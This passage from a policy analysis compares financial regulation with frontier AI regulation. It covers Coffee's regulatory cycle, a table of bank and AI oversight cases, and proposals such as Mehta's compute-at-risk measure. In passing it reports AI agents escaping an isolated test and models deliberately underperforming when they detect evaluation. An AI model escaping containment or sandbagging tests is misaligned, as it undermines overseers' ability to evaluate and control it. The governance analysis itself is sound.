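John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, added a political explanation in a 2012 article on the Dodd-Frank Act. He described a "regulatory sine curve", in which the strictness of financial oversight rises after a crash and then falls. Investors and taxpayers are numerous and poorly organised, so they overcome the industry's resistance only when a crash has made them angry. Later they lose interest, but the banks keep lobbying. Legislators can then weaken the law by amending it, and regulators can weaken it by granting exemptions, writing rules slowly or enforcing them leniently.

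The table places the main cases on the five questions about oversight. Its last column is the most direct test of Coffee's account.

| Case | Duties on paper | Checking | Sanctions | Who pays | Do the rules last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Ordinary bank rules | Ordinary examination | Top managers replaced | Shareholders and insurance fund; bondholders escaped | Congress restricted such rescues in 1991 |
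| Citigroup, 2008 | Limits on pay and dividends | Existing supervisors | Owners diluted | Bank paid for its guarantee | Congress ended this kind of rescue in 2010 |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Lighter than before 2018 | Examiners saw problems | Slow or missing until closure | Shareholders, bondholders and other banks | Rescue power remains |
| Largest US banks since 2010 | Much heavier | Resident examiners | Some public, mostly mild | Shareholders and bondholders in theory | Partly loosened since 2018 |
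| Credit Suisse and UBS since 2023 | Heavier proposed for UBS | Close supervision | Forced sale | Holders of the riskiest bonds; shareholders in part | Government is tightening them |
| HSBC, 2012 | Same law as other banks | Monitor for five years | Large payment, no conviction | The owners | Special terms ended in 2017 |
| US designation of nonbanks | Heavier | Federal Reserve | No test | No test | All four companies released by 2018 |
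| EU and UK technology suppliers | Heavier | Inspection powers | No fines for weak systems | No public guarantee | Too new to tell |
| EU rules for the most capable AI models | Heavier | Mostly developers' reports | None by early December 2026 | No capital requirement | Kept when other AI rules slipped |
| California and New York AI laws | Somewhat heavier | Published plans, incident reports | Small maximum penalties | Victims, unless they can sue | Congress may override them |
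| US orders to Anthropic and OpenAI, June 2026 | None in advance | Government tests | Models offline or restricted | Companies and their customers | Ended within weeks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Auditors | None in law | No change | Depends on the companies |
| US licence proposals and FRONTIER Act | Would be heavier | Would add inspectors or outside verifiers | Could block models | Little change | Not yet law |

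The American rules for large banks fit Coffee's account well. Congress tightened them two years after the crash and loosened them eight years later, and regulators are now cutting capital requirements. The designation of nonbanks eroded even faster, although Congress never repealed the power to designate them. The bank failures of 2023 led to a proposal for higher capital requirements, which never took effect. A crisis that lasts a few weeks and costs taxpayers nothing may not hold the public's attention long enough for stricter rules to take effect.

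Dodd-Frank's limit on rescuing open banks doesn't fit this pattern, because it has survived since 2010. One reason may be that only Congress can change it. By contrast, the Financial Stability Oversight Council had to review each company's designation as systemically important at least once a year and could vote to lift it, which gave companies repeated chances to argue for removal.

AI law fits Coffee's account least well. The EU passed the AI Act, and California and New York passed their own laws, before any catastrophe. Fear of a future disaster and the publicity that followed ChatGPT may have prompted these laws instead. In Washington, a new president revoked the old rules on his first day, which had more to do with an election than with fading attention. The incidents of 2026 then led to new controls under the same president, which is closer to what Coffee describes.

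Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, interprets the same pattern differently. She argues that legislators write laws badly in a panic and should give them expiry dates so that somebody has to review them. On her view, later loosening may correct a mistake. The two accounts differ on whether loosening follows evidence or lobbying, and the loosening alone doesn't show which is right. There was a reasonable case for raising the bank threshold in 2018, and lobbyists also supported it.

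A crisis can lead to a rescue and then to strict laws. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI developers might neglect precautions because they expect the government to help them after a disaster, a problem known as charity hazard. It treats a bailout and a regulatory backlash as partly mutually exclusive, so anyone who expects a backlash should worry less about charity hazard. Banks' experience weakens this argument, since the government rescued Citigroup in 2008 and imposed tougher rules on it within a few years. Owners who expect a rescue may not care much about a law that comes later.

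### Proposals to apply bank rules to AI

Some scholars have borrowed ideas from the regulation of finance or of utilities such as electricity companies. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expect a few producers, perhaps one, to dominate the market for the most capable models, because training a leading model is expensive but serving each additional customer is cheap. A $1.4 billion training run costs $1,400 per customer with a million customers and $140 with ten million, which gives the largest seller a big advantage.

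They suggest that regulators may need to treat such producers like public utilities, with standards for price, quality, safety and equal access, and should recognise that the models are gaining systemic importance. They see one possible benefit in concentration, because a company with few competitors has less reason to rush an unsafe product to market, but a dominant company may also capture its regulator. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to let customers go on depending on one supplier, as utility regulation does, or to prepare for that supplier to disappear, as a bank's resolution plan does.

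The most detailed translation of bank rules is by Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. It covers models that developers use internally, which most laws barely touch, and would start as a voluntary scheme. Developers would have to build up safety buffers, meaning more testing, audits and restrictions, in proportion to the risk. Mehta measures a model's potential for damage by multiplying three quantities:

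compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model trained with 10^27 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2, scores 10^26. A smaller model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.9, scores about 2.2 × 10^26, so it needs the stronger safeguards. Ranking the models by compute alone would reverse the order.

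A completely isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach value for models above a certain level of capability. The minimum matters because an estimate made just before OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated test in July would have put their reach close to zero.

Another measure weights testing hours by the tester's independence and access to the model. In Mehta's illustration, testers who can see the inside of a model get an access weight of 1, and those who can only send it questions get 0.2. If a developer's own staff test for 1,000 hours with full access and officials set their independence at 0.3, that counts as 300 hours. The same time from fully independent outsiders who can only ask questions counts as 200. Developers would therefore have a reason to give outside testers fuller access.

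Mehta would designate the most important developers as "systemically important AI institutions" and base their requirements on the whole company. The requirements would tighten when capabilities advanced quickly and relax when progress slowed, as some bank capital rules do when lending grows or slows. Mehta hopes that rules which visibly relax will survive changes of government better than rules that only get stricter.

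Two other papers focus on banks and investors that use the same AI models. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes stress tests in which many firms' models fail at the same time, and a capital surcharge for models that behave too much alike. Nagaraj and Lee want caps and a charge that rises with reliance on a shared model, comparable to the surcharge on the largest banks. They reason that each bank ignores the risk its choice creates for others, so the market will not limit the concentration by itself. Both proposals rest on theoretical models. Both also put the cost on the firms that use the AI models, so it would affect developers only through lost sales.

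### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Money can repair many of the losses that banks cause, but not deaths from an engineered disease. Mehta notes that central banks can lend freely if capital runs out, whereas no institution has an equivalent tool once a dangerous AI system has spread. Supporters of capital requirements can answer that the requirements also discourage risky behavior beforehand, by giving owners more to lose. This helps less when the possible harm is larger than the company's value. Mehta's scheme avoids part of the problem because its buffers are testing and restrictions instead of money.

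A model can also be copied. Closing a developer does nothing about a stolen copy of its model's trained parameters, so supervisors would have to put more effort into preventing theft than into planning an orderly closure. But copying helps customers who depend on the model, because another company with enough chips and the legal rights could keep the service running. That is easier than finding a buyer for a bank's bad loans, so a resolution plan for an AI developer might be shorter than a bank's, provided it also covered who would guard the model.

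An AI developer can fail without a run. Customers who are slow to leave a failing AI company don't lose savings, so they don't need to rush, and officials would probably have months to find a buyer. The nearest thing to a run so far involved staff, and capital would not have helped. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

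A developer can also cause great harm while it is profitable and its accounts give no warning. HSBC is a better precedent for this than Silicon Valley Bank, because it was a healthy company whose misconduct hurt outsiders. Bank regulators have rules for such cases, but as HSBC shows, these are the cases where their threats have been least believable.

Supervisors know less about AI than about banks. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' capital, so an auditor can look for numbers that don't add up. Mehta points out that no such equation exists for a model's abilities, and that some models deliberately perform worse when they detect a test. Capabilities can change within weeks, while lending booms take years. He adds that no market continuously prices a developer's risk. This has been less true since Anthropic listed its shares in November, but a share price reflects shareholders'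 losses, not those of accident victims.

One reply is that bank supervisors also started with little data. They needed decades of standard reports before they could measure the connections between banks, and AI regulators won't get comparable data unless they start collecting it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that officials with wide discretion can do damage. It argues that supervision should be used only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could succeed. It concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets this standard.

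The likelihood of success is the weakest part of that case. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had good data and legal authority but still acted too slowly, and the EU's AI Office has only a small team to evaluate models. Mehta also warns that ratios borrowed from banking could look rigorous and give false assurance. He suggests that regulators treat his measures as estimates and check them with exercises, such as a simulated model theft, that record how quickly companies and officials respond. If a developer's scores improved while the responses stayed slow, regulators would know not to rely on the scores.
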